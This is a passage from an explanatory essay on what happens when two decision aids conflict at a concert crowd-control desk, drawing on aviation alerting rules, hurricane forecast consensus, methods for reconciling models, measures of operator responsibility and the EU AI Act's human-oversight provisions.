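If each of two aids can do well, do poorly or fail, there are nine combinations, so an operator who worked through ten cases, as the nurses did, would meet each combination about once. The test would also need operators with no aid and operators with only one of the two. Without these comparisons, a control room couldn't tell whether the second aid had made decisions better or worse.

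*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* recommends measuring time to decision and confidence as well as accuracy. It would also be worth recording whether the operator noticed the conflict, which the used-car study of separate AI verdicts did not do. Test sessions could also serve as practice. In *Recommended Training Practices to Prepare Pilots to Cope with Information Conflicts*, Carroll, Sanchez and Wilt see a need for training because extra sources of information let pilots cross-check but also create conflicts.

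AI Frontiers acknowledges that joint testing is slower and more expensive than automated tests of an algorithm, and that it needs considerable expertise. But most of the Ohio State laboratory's earlier projects had only 20 to 30 participants, a number that a large event organiser could probably manage.

### A monitor that compares the aids

Testing will miss some conflicts, so a control room could also run a small program that compares the two outputs during the event. Before comparing them, the program has to match outputs for the same piece of ground and compatible times, and convert them to a common scale.

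Poor data alignment can cause false alarms. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) examined 11 months of alerts warning air traffic controllers that two aircraft were getting too close. Experts judged nearly all of the alerts, 313 in total, to be false. These false alerts occurred partly because the system had misaligned position data from different sensors.

A simple monitor for the passage could work like this:

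1. Collect the latest output from each aid, with the area and time it refers to.
2. If an aid is offline, out of date or not covering the area, display "no information" for it and don't count its silence as an all-clear.
3. Translate each output into the response it calls for: nothing, a check or an intervention. For an intervention, include the action, such as holding or opening the gate.
4. Record a mismatch if the levels differ or the actions are incompatible.
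5. Notify the operator if the mismatch persists, or immediately if it is in a region the team has marked as dangerous.
6. Name the aid that is warning, the area and the planned check.
7. Clear the notice only after the outputs have matched for a set time.
8. Log the conflict, the operator's response and what happened in the passage afterwards.

Step 3 lets the monitor catch two alerts that call for opposite actions. If both aids could express their evidence as Dempster-Shafer masses, the monitor could also use the conflict measure K, but most crowd software doesn't support this. The monitor could also compare trends and flag when one threat level is rising while the other is falling, before either crosses a threshold.

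The persistence rule in step 5 stops brief mismatches from raising an alarm. For example, the monitor might compare the aids every ten seconds. Just below both limits (second row of the sensor table), noise causes a mismatch in 37% of readings. When the cluster is walking back, the aids conflict in 95.5% of readings.

| Rule for notifying the operator | Chance of notice from noise near the limits | Chance of notice when the cluster walks back |
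|---|---|---|
| One mismatch | 37% | 95.5% |
| Three mismatches in a row | 5% | 87% |
| Five mismatches in six readings | 3% | 97% |

The last rule is clearly the best of the three at separating noise from a real conflict, but it takes up to a minute. If the passage is gaining 100 people a minute, that delay uses up a fifth of the time the fences need, so the rule shouldn't be used for dangerous conflicts. The percentages also hold only if errors change from one reading to the next. An umbrella may hide the same people for several minutes, and a rule that waits one minute won't filter out that error.

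Step 7 uses hysteresis, which means the condition for ending an alert is stricter than the condition for starting it. Larwood and colleagues describe a light that is green above 50% and red below it, so it flickers when the value hovers around 50%. With hysteresis, a density alert might start at 2 people per square metre and end only below 1.8. Larwood and colleagues add that a stage with hysteresis can steady an unstable one before it, but two unstable stages in a row may make the problem worse. A monitor without hysteresis could therefore flicker more than either of the aids it compares.

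The team can check its predictions against the log in step 8. If the analysis predicted 41 minutes of conflict in an evening and the log contains 90, the model of the crowd may be wrong, or somebody may have knocked a camera out of position. Vanderhaegen and Carsten observe that reviewing a system in use may show that the initial risk analysis was insufficient, and that people usually adapt the system only then. A sudden change in the number of conflicts after a software update would be another reason to repeat the tests.

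### Another alarm, and silence when both aids are wrong

A conflict notice gives the operator one more thing to deal with. Of the 26 air traffic controllers surveyed about false alerts in the 2024 study, 73% reported more workload and 38% reported poorer awareness of the situation. The US Department of Transportation (2013) advises against cockpit alerts for conditions the crew doesn't need to know about.

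Whether a conflict meets that standard depends on how much information the notice contains. At the earlier illustrative rates, only 68 of the 1,440 disagreements involve danger, so a light that indicates only "aids disagree" would mean a 4.7% chance of danger. The operator would do better to look at the aids themselves, because a lone warning from the predictor means a much higher risk than one from the detector. The monitor can only make sure that the operator notices a contradiction already on the screens. It adds no evidence about the crowd, and it may not be worth having when two large displays are side by side.

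Comparing outputs cannot detect an error that both aids make. The aids agree when both raise a false alarm about a busker, and also when both miss a real danger. The operator might also become less vigilant when the monitor raises no alert. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Safety Gating for Vision–Language–Action Manipulation Under Domain Shift* warns that operators may over-rely on a protective layer for robots, although that layer monitors a single system.

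People can look for dangers that both aids missed by checking the cameras when neither has raised an alarm, but random checks would rarely find one. If the aids' errors are independent, about one in 1,400 intervals without an alarm is dangerous, so an operator who checked six of these intervals per event would need more than 230 events to expect a single find. Checks aimed at the likeliest trouble, such as the minutes after a full train arrives or a camera with rain on its lens, should find more.

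## How can conflicts be settled?

Arbitration is any rule or mechanism that chooses between conflicting aids or merges their outputs. A designer can set such a rule before the aids go into service, a program can apply one while they run, or the operator can decide when a conflict arises. The operator can see the situation at hand, which the designer can't, but may have only a minute to decide, while the designer has months.

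### What a designer can decide in advance

When two alerting systems cover the same hazard, the designer has to decide when each may alert and what each tells the operator. Kuchar gives three options for the first decision (top half of the table) and three for the second (bottom half).

| Option | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous: both systems watch the hazard all the time | The terrain warning systems GPWS and EGPWS | One alerts and the other doesn't, or they alert in an unexpected order |
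| Complete inhibition: one system goes silent when the other takes over | TCAS stops when a parallel approach begins, and a specialised system replaces it | The threat level jumps at the handover, or the pilot doesn't know which system is on |
| Partitioned: both run, but only one tracks each hazard | The specialised system tracks the aircraft approaching the parallel runway, and TCAS tracks all other traffic | Aircraft pass back and forth between the systems, and each system may command a manoeuvre that suits only its own target |
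| Identical output | Two systems share one "Climb" message | The pilot can't tell which system alerted, even when it matters |
| One gives status, the other commands | EGPWS displays terrain and GPWS commands "Pull Up", as in Kuchar's 1998 account | The pilot has to interpret status information that comes without a command |
| Both command independently | TCAS commands a climb while another system's procedure calls for a climbing turn | One manoeuvre undermines or contradicts the other |

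The concert organisers could try most of these methods. After the last song everyone walks back towards the station, so a movement detector trained on arrivals would raise alerts throughout the exit. Turning the detector off at the end of the show would stop these alerts, but it would then miss a real surge when the passage is likely to be fullest.

The organisers could instead divide the site, using the density predictor for the square and the anomaly detector for the passage. The aids could then no longer contradict each other about the same place, but only one aid would monitor each place.

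If both aids had identical output, the operator would see the same amber light whichever one gave a warning. But at the illustrative error rates used earlier, the risk is about seven times as high after a density warning alone as after a movement warning alone.

US guidance now discourages switching off TCAS commands near parallel runways. The FAA's *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024) acknowledges that pilots flying a correct parallel approach will occasionally get an unwanted command. But the commands can also protect against aircraft that have nothing to do with the approach, and the FAA considers that protection worth the unwanted commands. It wants crews to keep TCAS commands on as much as possible in flight.

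The same guidance partly answers Kuchar's worry about the climbing turn. On certain closely spaced approaches, a pilot who has to break away makes the breakout turn but follows TCAS for the climb or descent, even if the controller's instruction differs. If the turn makes it hard to reach the vertical speed that TCAS commands, the pilot should stop turning. This works because the two instructions mostly concern different directions. Similarly, staff at the concert could follow one aid for the station route and the other for the gate, although what happens at either place soon affects the other.

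### Windshear, terrain, then traffic

Aviation also ranks its alerts. FAA's *AC 25-23* (2000), which covers the installation of terrain warning systems, recommends that only one alert sound at a time and that alerts needing immediate action come first. Its example has 21 positions, including these:

| Position | Alert |
|---|---|
| 1 | Windshear warning when the aircraft is already in a dangerous change of wind |
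| 2–4 | Terrain warnings that command "Pull Up" |
| 5 | Windshear warning when the danger is still ahead |
| 7–9 | Lesser terrain alerts, including "Too low, terrain" |
| 20 | TCAS command to climb or descend |
| 21 | TCAS traffic advisory |

Most of the other positions are spoken altitudes and less urgent cautions. This document is older, but its principle is still in use. In *AC 20-182A* (2016), on weather radar, the FAA asks installers to ensure that all aircraft alerts have a priority order, and refers them to an example in a later terrain warning standard.

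The order determines which alert sounds first, and a separate rule determines which one pilots should obey. The FAA's 2024 guidance on this is clearer than any rule the crews at Überlingen had. Under it, a stall warning, a windshear warning or a terrain "Pull Up" takes precedence over a TCAS command, and a TCAS command takes precedence over the controller's instructions. A stall warning also stops TCAS from issuing commands. Controllers who know that a crew is following TCAS must not give contrary instructions.

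Even so, the two documents don't fully settle a case like the LaGuardia departure, where the pilot heard "descend, descend" and "too low, terrain" together. In the 2000 order, the terrain alert would sound first. But "too low, terrain" isn't a "Pull Up" warning, so the 2024 rule doesn't clearly put it above TCAS. The older document's advice for a terrain caution is to check the flight path and, if in doubt, climb. The newer document's advice is to use judgement when terrain and TCAS alerts conflict. A pilot in the same position today would have better guidance but might still have to choose which alert to follow.

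Ranking can also hide useful information. Suppose the control room let movement alerts silence density alerts. In the earlier example of 10,000 intervals, the operator would see only a movement alert in 1,120 intervals, with a 12.5% chance of danger. But both aids would have warned in 175 of those intervals, where the chance of danger is 72%. A better design would delay the second sound and keep both alerts on the screen.

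The one-alert rule has an exception for older aircraft whose separate systems can't be ranked. If their alerts can sound together, the FAA requires the words to be understandable and the lights not to be confusing. A control room with two sealed products from different suppliers is in much the same position, and understandable, unconfusing alerts may be the most it can achieve without the suppliers' help. If the suppliers cooperate, they can also change the thresholds or the response itself, as Song and Kuchar propose.

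### What a program can decide while the aids run

A program that receives both outputs could always follow one aid, such as the density predictor. It could also take a vote, but two aids that disagree always tie, so the tie-break rule would decide the outcome. That rule would raise an alarm either when at least one aid warns or only when both do.

Votes can be more useful when taken over time. Rabenoro and colleagues repeat a test on an engine over a long period and raise a higher-level indicator if most of the results show an anomaly. This would filter out brief false alarms at the concert, but it wouldn't settle a lasting conflict.

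If both aids forecast the same quantity, a program can weight them by their past accuracy. Suppose neither forecast is biased and their errors are independent, with standard deviations s₁ and s₂. The most accurate weighted average gives the first forecast a weight of

w₁ = s₂² / (s₁² + s₂²).

If two density predictors have standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2 people per square metre, the better one gets a weight of 0.8 and the other 0.2. When they forecast 1.8 and 2.3, the combined forecast is 1.9, with a standard deviation of about 0.09. A plain average has a standard deviation of 0.11, which is worse than using the better predictor alone.

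The combined forecast is also below the threshold of 2, so the operator would get no alert and might never learn that one predictor had forecast 2.3.

If the control room has the error rates, a program can use Bayes' rule to combine a density forecast and a movement score, which it can't average.

### How hurricane forecasters combine models

Hurricane forecasting provides a large public record of what happens when people combine disagreeing models. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the US National Hurricane Center's official results for the 2025 season. Track error is the distance between the forecast and actual positions of a storm's centre.

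Forecasters call a combination of models a consensus. The simplest is an average. A more complex one, HCCA, weights models by their past performance and tries to correct their biases. These are average track errors for the Atlantic, in nautical miles:

| Forecast | 24 hours ahead | 72 hours ahead | 120 hours ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official forecast, issued by human forecasters | 31.1 | 81.4 | 168.5 |
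| HCCA, weighted consensus | 31.3 | 87.4 | 162.4 |
| TVCA, averaged consensus | 36.2 | 98.8 | 189.7 |
| Google DeepMind, average of its ensemble | 26.4 | 66.5 | 173.1 |
| European global model | 37.8 | 102.7 | 174.5 |
| US global model | 46.0 | 128.6 | 362.3 |

HCCA's errors were 11% to 15% smaller than TVCA's at every lead time. At 120 hours, TVCA did worse than the European model alone, probably because the average included less accurate models. Weighting helped less with the strength of Atlantic storms, for which HCCA and the corresponding average, IVCN, were about equally accurate.

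Google DeepMind's model beat HCCA at seven of the eight lead times in the Atlantic. In the eastern Pacific, its 72-hour error was 45.3 nautical miles, compared with 57.3 for HCCA and 52.6 for the official forecast. The 2025 season was the first in which the center used AI models in live forecasting. A method that learns weights from past performance has little basis for giving a new model much weight, even an accurate one.

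The Google forecast is itself the average of many runs, so its result doesn't show that averaging is pointless. In a comparison covering 2023 to 2025 that did not include the Google forecast, the best single model for Atlantic tracks had about 5% less skill than the consensus aids at most lead times.

In the Atlantic, human forecasters beat HCCA at every lead time except 120 hours, though the difference was tiny at 12 and 24 hours. They could see the models' forecasts, so this shows that people can improve on a set of forecasts, but not how well they would do alone. From 2023 to 2025, their forecasts also changed less between updates than HCCA's did, which makes them easier to plan around.

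Models disagreed widely about Hurricane Melissa before it struck Jamaica in October 2025, and the winds steering the storm were weak, according to slides from NOAA, the parent agency of the National Hurricane Center. Four days before landfall, the center's official forecast put a major hurricane over western Jamaica and was off by only 11 nautical miles. By preliminary figures, it outperformed nearly all the available models. But this is only one storm, remembered as a success, and it may not be typical.

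A control room could copy some of the hurricane center's method for two density predictors, but doing so would be harder for a density predictor and an anomaly detector. The hurricane models all forecast the same quantity, the storm's position. The actual position is known within days, and the center issued 538 forecasts in the two ocean basins in 2025. Averaging also assumes that every model is working. If one predictor's camera is covered, averaging its forecast with a good one gives a worse forecast than the good one alone.

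### Using disagreements to correct the models

A disagreement can also help show which model is wrong. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) presents a procedure, Reconcile, for two models that predict the probability of the same yes-or-no event. It uses past cases with known outcomes, so a control room would run it between events and use the corrected models at the next one.

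1. Find all the cases where the two probabilities differ by more than a chosen amount, ε.
2. Stop if these make up less than a chosen share of all cases, α.
3. Otherwise, split them into cases where model A gives the higher probability and cases where model B does.
4. In each group, compare how often the event happened with each model's average prediction.
5. Choose the model and group with the largest error, taking the size of the group into account, and shift all of that model's predictions in the group by the average error.
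6. Return to step 1 with the corrected model.

Suppose a control room has records of 10,000 intervals. In 1,000 of them, model A gives a 30% chance of dangerous crowding and model B gives 10%. In the rest they agree. Crowding became dangerous in 120 of the 1,000 disputed intervals, or 12%, so A was 18 percentage points too high and B was 2 points too low. Reconcile lowers A's predictions for those intervals to 12%. The models now differ by 2 points, so the procedure stops if ε is 5 points.

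At least one model always has a detectable error in a large enough group. If A's average is more than ε above B's, the true rate can't be within ε/2 of both. Shifting the predictions by the average error, Δ, then lowers the model's mean squared error by

(share of cases in the group) × Δ².

In the example, A's mean squared error falls by 0.1 × 0.18² = 0.00324. Every round lowers one model's error by at least αε²/16, and the error can't fall below zero, so the procedure has to end. The two models then differ by more than ε in less than a fraction α of cases, and each is at least as accurate on the records as it was at the start.

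Two equally accurate models can therefore disagree widely only if someone declines to improve them. This is consistent with the earlier findings on predictive multiplicity, because those studies compared models of a fixed type. A corrected model is the original plus a list of exceptions, so it may no longer be of that type.

The records must be new to both models. To carry the guarantee over to future cases, Roth and colleagues need a number of records on the order of

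1 / (α³ε²),

leaving out constants and slowly growing terms. They call this remarkably little, since it doesn't depend on how complex the models are. It would still be a lot for a concert. With α and ε both at 10%, it comes to about 100,000 intervals, or nearly 2,800 six-hour events. Reconcile may well work with fewer in practice, but the theory also assumes independent records, and one ten-minute interval in a crowd is closely related to the next.

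Roth and colleagues stress that the procedure guarantees agreement but not accuracy, so errors that both models share can remain. They also describe a version in which anyone can challenge a model by naming a group of cases, such as rainy evenings. If the group is large enough and the model's average prediction for it is clearly wrong, the model is corrected.

Two models can also give nearly the same probability and still imply different actions. If the operator acts only when the probability is above 5%, predictions of 4% and 6% conflict. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) describes an extension by Du and colleagues that makes the models agree on the best action as well.

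Roth and colleagues suggest devoting more time and expertise to the few cases still in dispute, perhaps with a panel of experts, or giving the person concerned the benefit of the doubt. In a crowd, that would mean treating the disputed interval as dangerous. But when danger is rare, even a few disputed cases can include a large share of the dangerous ones. If the models agree on 99% of 10,000 intervals, and 200 intervals are dangerous, the 100 disputed intervals could include half of the dangerous ones.

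### When a merged score or an AI decides

Any method that produces a single answer can hide the conflict behind it. An 11% risk could come from one high estimate and one low one, or from two slightly raised estimates. The first case calls for checking why the aids disagree, but the second may not. The used-car study suggests that people who see a combined verdict may also assume that somebody has already dealt with the disagreement.

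Rabenoro and colleagues try to avoid this in engine maintenance, where operators would not accept a program that gives only a verdict. Their program selects a limited number of expert-designed indicators, so that the person making the final decision can partly follow the reasoning. They accept some loss of accuracy to achieve this, which seems sensible for the crowd desk too, because an operator who can see that a score depends on a rain-smeared camera can give that score less weight.

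A control room could also use an AI model to evaluate both outputs and indicate which aid to follow. This arbiter would be a third aid with its own errors, and the operator could trust it too much, as the nurses did with misleading predictions. Its accuracy could also make it seem far more useful than it is. In the earlier example, the aids disagree in 1,440 intervals, 68 of which are dangerous. An arbiter that always chose the aid that raised no alarm would be right in 95% of these intervals but miss all 68 dangerous ones.

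Anyone buying such an arbiter should therefore ask how many of the 68 it catches. The operator also needs a way to overrule it. Some autopilots can carry out TCAS commands, and the FAA tells crews to watch the autopilot closely and fly manually if the aircraft isn't following the commands.

### What the operator needs

The display can show the combined result alongside the evidence. In Couch and Miller's design, the overall result can be "enemy" while the pilot still sees that one sensor's reading is neutral.

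For the passage, such a display might show "Density in ten minutes: 1.8, likely range 1.6 to 2.0, limit 2, whole passage covered" next to "Movement: 5, limit 3, one group near the station end". The display should also include the camera image, since the experiments on speckled images suggest that a confidence figure alone may not be enough.

Dorneich and colleagues designed a cockpit display that sorts alerts from separate systems by how much time the pilot has to respond. Alerts that need a response within 60 seconds get a spoken command, which comes from the direction of the threat or of the required manoeuvre. Problems that may matter within ten minutes get a different sound for each type of hazard, and those further in the future get a subtle cue that the pilot can leave for later. Nine pilots tried a prototype in six simulated scenarios, and the designers then revised it. This small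 usability test can't show whether the display would prevent accidents.

Even with a good display, the operator still has to work out what a combination of alerts means. According to the FAA's *Consideration for Alerting* (2013), US rules require cockpit alerts to help the crew determine the right action even when there are several. One method is a "collector message", which replaces several alerts when their combination needs its own procedure. Losing two hydraulic systems, for example, calls for different steps from losing one. The crowd desk could do the same for conflicts, replacing a red light and a green one with the message "Movement alert, density normal: check camera 4 and send a steward".

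When there is no time to check, the operator needs a safe default. For a pilot who doubts a terrain caution, the default is to climb, which nearly always takes the aircraft away from the ground. A TCAS command leaves even less time, and the FAA advises pilots to respond immediately unless they are certain that the aircraft they see is the one that triggered the command and that it poses no danger. If TCAS strengthens or reverses its command, the crew has 2.5 seconds to respond.

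Neither position of the concert gate is safe in this sense. Redirecting new arrivals at the station is a better default, and it only makes them walk farther.

The control room can calculate when to stop checking and use the default. With the earlier limit of 800 people and five minutes for the redirection to work, a passage that holds N people and gains g a minute leaves this many minutes for checking:

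(800 − N) / g − 5.

With 300 people inside and the number rising by 60 a minute, the operator has just over three minutes. If a steward needs two minutes to reach the spot and report, the operator should redirect people first whenever the number is rising by more than about 71 a minute. The calculation depends on an accurate count, so a blocked camera is another reason to redirect early.

### A decision table for the concert

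The table below is an example for an invented site. People who know the exits, the crowd and the available staff would have to write a real table and test it in exercises.

| What the desk shows | First step | If the check confirms a problem, or time runs out |
|---|---|---|
| No alerts, both aids working | Watch the cameras, especially after a full train arrives | Act on what the camera shows, even without an alert |
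| Density alert in the passage, movement normal | Redirect new arrivals, then check how full the square is | Keep the gate open if the square has room |
| Movement alert in the passage, density normal | Check the camera, send a steward and move guards to the fences | Redirect new arrivals, and leave the gate alone until someone has seen the passage |
| Both alerts in the passage | Redirect new arrivals at once and send stewards to both ends | Keep the gate open if the square has room, and call for emergency help if people can't move |
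| Density alert in the square, movement alert in the passage | Redirect new arrivals at once and send stewards to both ends | Lead people out from the station end before closing the gate |
| One aid offline or not covering the area | Ignore its silence and check the camera | Redirect new arrivals |

The operator redirects people immediately after a density alert but checks first after a movement alert, because under the illustrative error rates a density warning alone is more serious than a movement warning alone. The order could reverse with a better movement detector or a worse predictor, so the table needs a review whenever either supplier changes its software.

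The hardest case in the table is a crowded square with trouble in the passage. Leading people out from the station end takes time, and those nearest the gate are the last to benefit. If planners expect this combination, they could add a side exit halfway along the passage so the operator no longer has to choose between two bad positions for the gate.

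## Who is responsible for the operator's choice?

Suppose the concert organisers never wrote a decision table. The movement detector raises an alert, the density forecast stays at 1.8, and the operator leaves the gate open. Ten minutes later a crush injures several people. Investigators will ask why the operator ignored the movement alert. If the operator had closed the gate and the crush had happened behind it, they would ask why the operator ignored the density forecast.

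In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) distinguish role responsibility, the duties a person must answer for, from causal responsibility, the person's actual contribution to the outcome. The operator has role responsibility for the gate because operating it is their job. Their causal responsibility is less clear, because the suppliers set the thresholds and the organisers put two aids on one desk without a rule for conflicts between them.

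Hindsight distorts judgments of blame. At the illustrative error rates used earlier, the detector warns alone in 945 of 10,000 intervals, and 14 of those are dangerous. An operator who left the gate open every time would be right in 931 cases, but an inquiry would examine only one of the 14 in which the operator was wrong. The Überlingen investigators looked beyond the crew's choice and found that the rules for a conflict between TCAS and a controller were unclear.

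### Can an interface weaken accountability?

Cummings argues in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006) that a computer aid can make people feel less accountable for what they do with it. She calls this a moral buffer, a psychological distance between people and the consequences of their actions. It can grow when the harm is far away and when users treat the computer as a legitimate authority.

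Cummings' main civilian example is APACHE, a tool that hospitals use to judge when further treatment would be futile. Its designers recommended it only for consultation. She worries that overworked staff will rely on it because it has usually been right, and eventually feel that the computer made the decision to end life support. She presents this as a possibility and gives no evidence that it has happened.

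The evidence she cites for the general claim is suggestive. Friedman and Millett interviewed 29 male computer science students and found that they held computers at least partly responsible for computer errors. For the effect of distance, she cites Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments. By her account, 70% of participants refused to give what they believed were electric shocks to a person they could see, and 35% refused when the person was out of sight. A crowd operator, who watches people on a screen, is somewhere between these two conditions. The operator is also trying to prevent harm, while Milgram's participants were under orders to cause it.

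An experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, which Cummings describes, is more useful for a control room. People who had to justify their strategies and results on simulated flights made fewer automation bias errors and performed better overall. In Skitka's other work, telling students to verify every instruction had not helped, so having to explain a decision may help more than a reminder to be careful.

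Cummings' paper doesn't discuss two aids that disagree, and a conflict could make it either harder or easier for the operator to shift responsibility to a computer. The operator can't say that the computer decided, because the two aids supported different choices. But the operator can defend either choice by pointing to an aid, the density display for an open gate or the alert for a closed one. A short note written at the time, such as "camera 4 checked, people moving, steward sent", would make it harder to use an aid as an excuse afterwards. It would also protect an operator who chose sensibly and was unlucky.

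### How much of the decision is the operator's?

Douer and Meyer measure causal responsibility by how far a person's actions depend on something other than the aid. Let Y be the aid's output and X the person's action. The unpredictability of X, called its entropy, is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where p(x) is the probability of each action. H(X|Y) is the average unpredictability that remains for someone who has seen the aid's output. The person's share of responsibility is

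H(X|Y) / H(X).

Suppose an aid warns in half of all intervals and the operator intervenes in half of them.

| How often the operator's action matches the aid | Operator's responsibility |
|---|---|
| Always | 0% |
| 90% of the time | 47% |
| 75% of the time | 81% |
| 50% of the time | 100% |

The operator's share of responsibility rises quickly, because even occasional departures from the aid make the operator much harder to predict. A high share doesn't mean the operator chose well, since an operator who ignored the aid and tossed a coin would score 100%.

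Douer and Meyer tested the measure on 60 students, most of them engineers, who played quality inspectors. The students judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective, while a red or green light showed an aid's classification. One aid was right 69% of the time and the other 87%. The researchers varied how much the lengths of good and defective items overlapped, so that the students' own ability matched that of either the weaker aid or the stronger one. A second experiment gave 30 students with low ability two strong aids. One was set to match the students' priorities, and the other was set to flag items so readily that it flagged about 80% of them.

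The theoretical share in the table is what a person would contribute by combining both sources perfectly. The felt share is the average of three ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Student's ability | Aid | Theoretical share | Measured share | Felt share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Low | Strong | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| High | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| High | Strong | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
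| Low (second experiment) | Strong, same priorities | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Low (second experiment) | Strong, very cautious | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

The measured shares followed the theory closely, with a correlation of 0.98 across the six averages. The large exception was weak students with a strong aid that shared their priorities. The theory predicted that they would contribute about an eighth of the decision, but they contributed nearly half. In the first experiment, they would have done better by copying the light.

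The students' sense of responsibility rose and fell with their measured share (a correlation of 0.94). Douer and Meyer conclude that people judged their contribution quite accurately. That seems a little strong, because a rating from 1 to 7 can't be matched to a percentage such as 46%. The ratings show that the students knew when they were contributing more, but not whether they felt the right amount of responsibility. The ratings also depended more on how good the students thought the aid was than on how much they had contributed.

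For two aids, the natural extension is to replace Y with both outputs. Suppose the concert operator always acts when both aids warn and never when neither does. When they conflict, the operator looks at the camera and acts half the time. Conflicts make up 14.4% of intervals at the illustrative rates, so they leave 0.144 bits of unpredictability. The operator's actions have 0.435 bits in total, which gives a share of

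0.144 / 0.435 = 33%.

All of that 33% comes from the conflicts, since the aids determine everything else. If the organisers introduced a rule to follow the density predictor in every conflict, and the operator obeyed it, the share would fall to zero. Most of the operator's causal responsibility would in effect move to whoever wrote the rule. A rule to check the camera and then decide would leave some of it with the operator.

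Douer and Meyer tested one aid at a time, so their results don't show how much responsibility people take on, or feel, when two aids conflict. Their second experiment offers a hint, because students took on more responsibility when the aid's priorities differed from their own. But neither that result nor the 33% could settle an inquiry, because the measure is an average over many decisions. Douer and Meyer warn that it doesn't assess responsibility for a single past event.

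### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems that it classes as high-risk. Under the rule, which the European Commission's *Article 14* gives in its July 2026 version, suppliers must deliver such a system in a form that enables the people overseeing it, as appropriate, to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and watch for faults and unexpected performance
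- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- intervene or stop it safely

Article 14 doesn't mention several systems used together. The power to override an aid is little help in a conflict, because following either aid means overriding the other. Interpreting an output correctly could include knowing what it means when another aid disagrees, but the article doesn't state this.

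For remote biometric identification, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and borders. Cummings instead suggests involving as few people as possible, since people tend to feel less responsible for a task in a group. Separate confirmation may avoid some of that problem, but it would take time that a crowd operator may not have.

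None of this is in force yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, and its preamble mentions late technical standards and a heavier compliance burden than expected. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. For AI built into products such as lifts and toys, the date is 2 August 2028, according to CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*.

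Even then, Article 14 may cover only one of the crowd aids, or neither. A stand-alone system is high-risk only if its intended purpose matches a use on a fixed list. The list covers eight areas, including law enforcement and critical infrastructure, but crowd safety is not a separate area, so a density predictor isn't high-risk just because it concerns safety.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) come closest to addressing a combination of aids. Where several AI systems form part of a more complex one, and their joint outputs materially influence an individual decision, the draft treats them as a single system for classification. This is meant to stop suppliers from avoiding the rules by splitting a product into parts. A program that merged the density forecast and the movement score might well fit this description.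 Two separate products whose outputs are combined only by the operator are a harder case, and it is unclear whether holding a gate for a whole crowd counts as an individual decision. The Commission notes that the guidelines are non-binding, and they don't cover how a combined system should be overseen.

The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires the technical file for a high-risk system to describe, where applicable, how the system interacts or can interact with other AI systems. But two aids that exchange no data might not count as interacting.

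### The cockpit as a comparison

Aviation regulators consider a new alert together with those already in the cockpit, as the FAA's guidance on priority order shows. The installer therefore has to work out how the alerts function together before the aircraft flies with them.

This doesn't always work, as Boeing's incomplete simulator tests of the 737 MAX showed. Control rooms also change more easily than cockpits, and an organiser could add an aid from a new supplier shortly before an event. A one-off approval would soon be out of date, so a duty to recheck the combination after each change would suit a control room better.

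### Supplier, organiser or operator?

The argument for making suppliers responsible is that they know the most about their own aids. The density supplier knows how long its forecast takes to react to a new trend, and a single correction would help every customer. But the two suppliers may not know which other aids the operator uses, and no supplier can test its product against every other one on the market.

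EU law requires some sharing of this knowledge, though mostly in other situations. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, an organiser who changes an aid's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The original supplier must then pass on known limitations and failure modes and give access for testing, unless it clearly specified in advance that its product was not to be turned into a high-risk system. Article 25 also requires a written agreement when one company's product goes into another's high-risk system, but two products used side by side may not meet that condition. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) observes that real supply chains are often far more complex than the roles in the Act. Organisers would be wise to write the same disclosure duties into their contracts.

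The strongest case is for holding the organisers mainly responsible, because they decided to use the two aids together. They can test both on old footage, write the rule for conflicts and train staff to follow it. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, organisations using a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 26 doesn't mention conflicts between aids, but an operator with no instruction on them would be hard to call properly trained for this desk. A small festival may lack the expertise to do all this, but it could pay one supplier to deliver and test both aids as a package, which would move much of the work to a more capable company.

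The operator should still carry some responsibility, since only the operator can see what is happening at the time, and having to justify decisions seems to improve them. But it would be unfair to require the operator to guess which aid is right. It would be fairer to require the operator to make the checks that time allows, act on the results and record the reason for the choice.

These invented failures at the concert show how the responsibility might divide.

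| What went wrong | Who could best have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The predictor takes several minutes to detect a new trend, and the supplier never told the organisers | The supplier |
| The organisers knew about the delay but wrote no rule for a lone movement alert | The organisers |
| The rule was to check camera 4, but urgent radio calls took up all the operator's time | The organisers, who decided the staffing |
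| The operator had a rule, a working camera and enough time, but didn't look | The operator |
| The operator followed the rule, and the rule was wrong | The organisers, unless they relied on false information from a supplier |

The operator also needs permission to break the rule. If the rule in the table is to keep the gate closed and the camera shows people falling against it, the operator has to be able to open it without first finding a manager. Douer and Meyer note the known problem of operators who have a duty but lack the authority to carry it out. If the organisers keep control of the gate, they should also answer for the delay.
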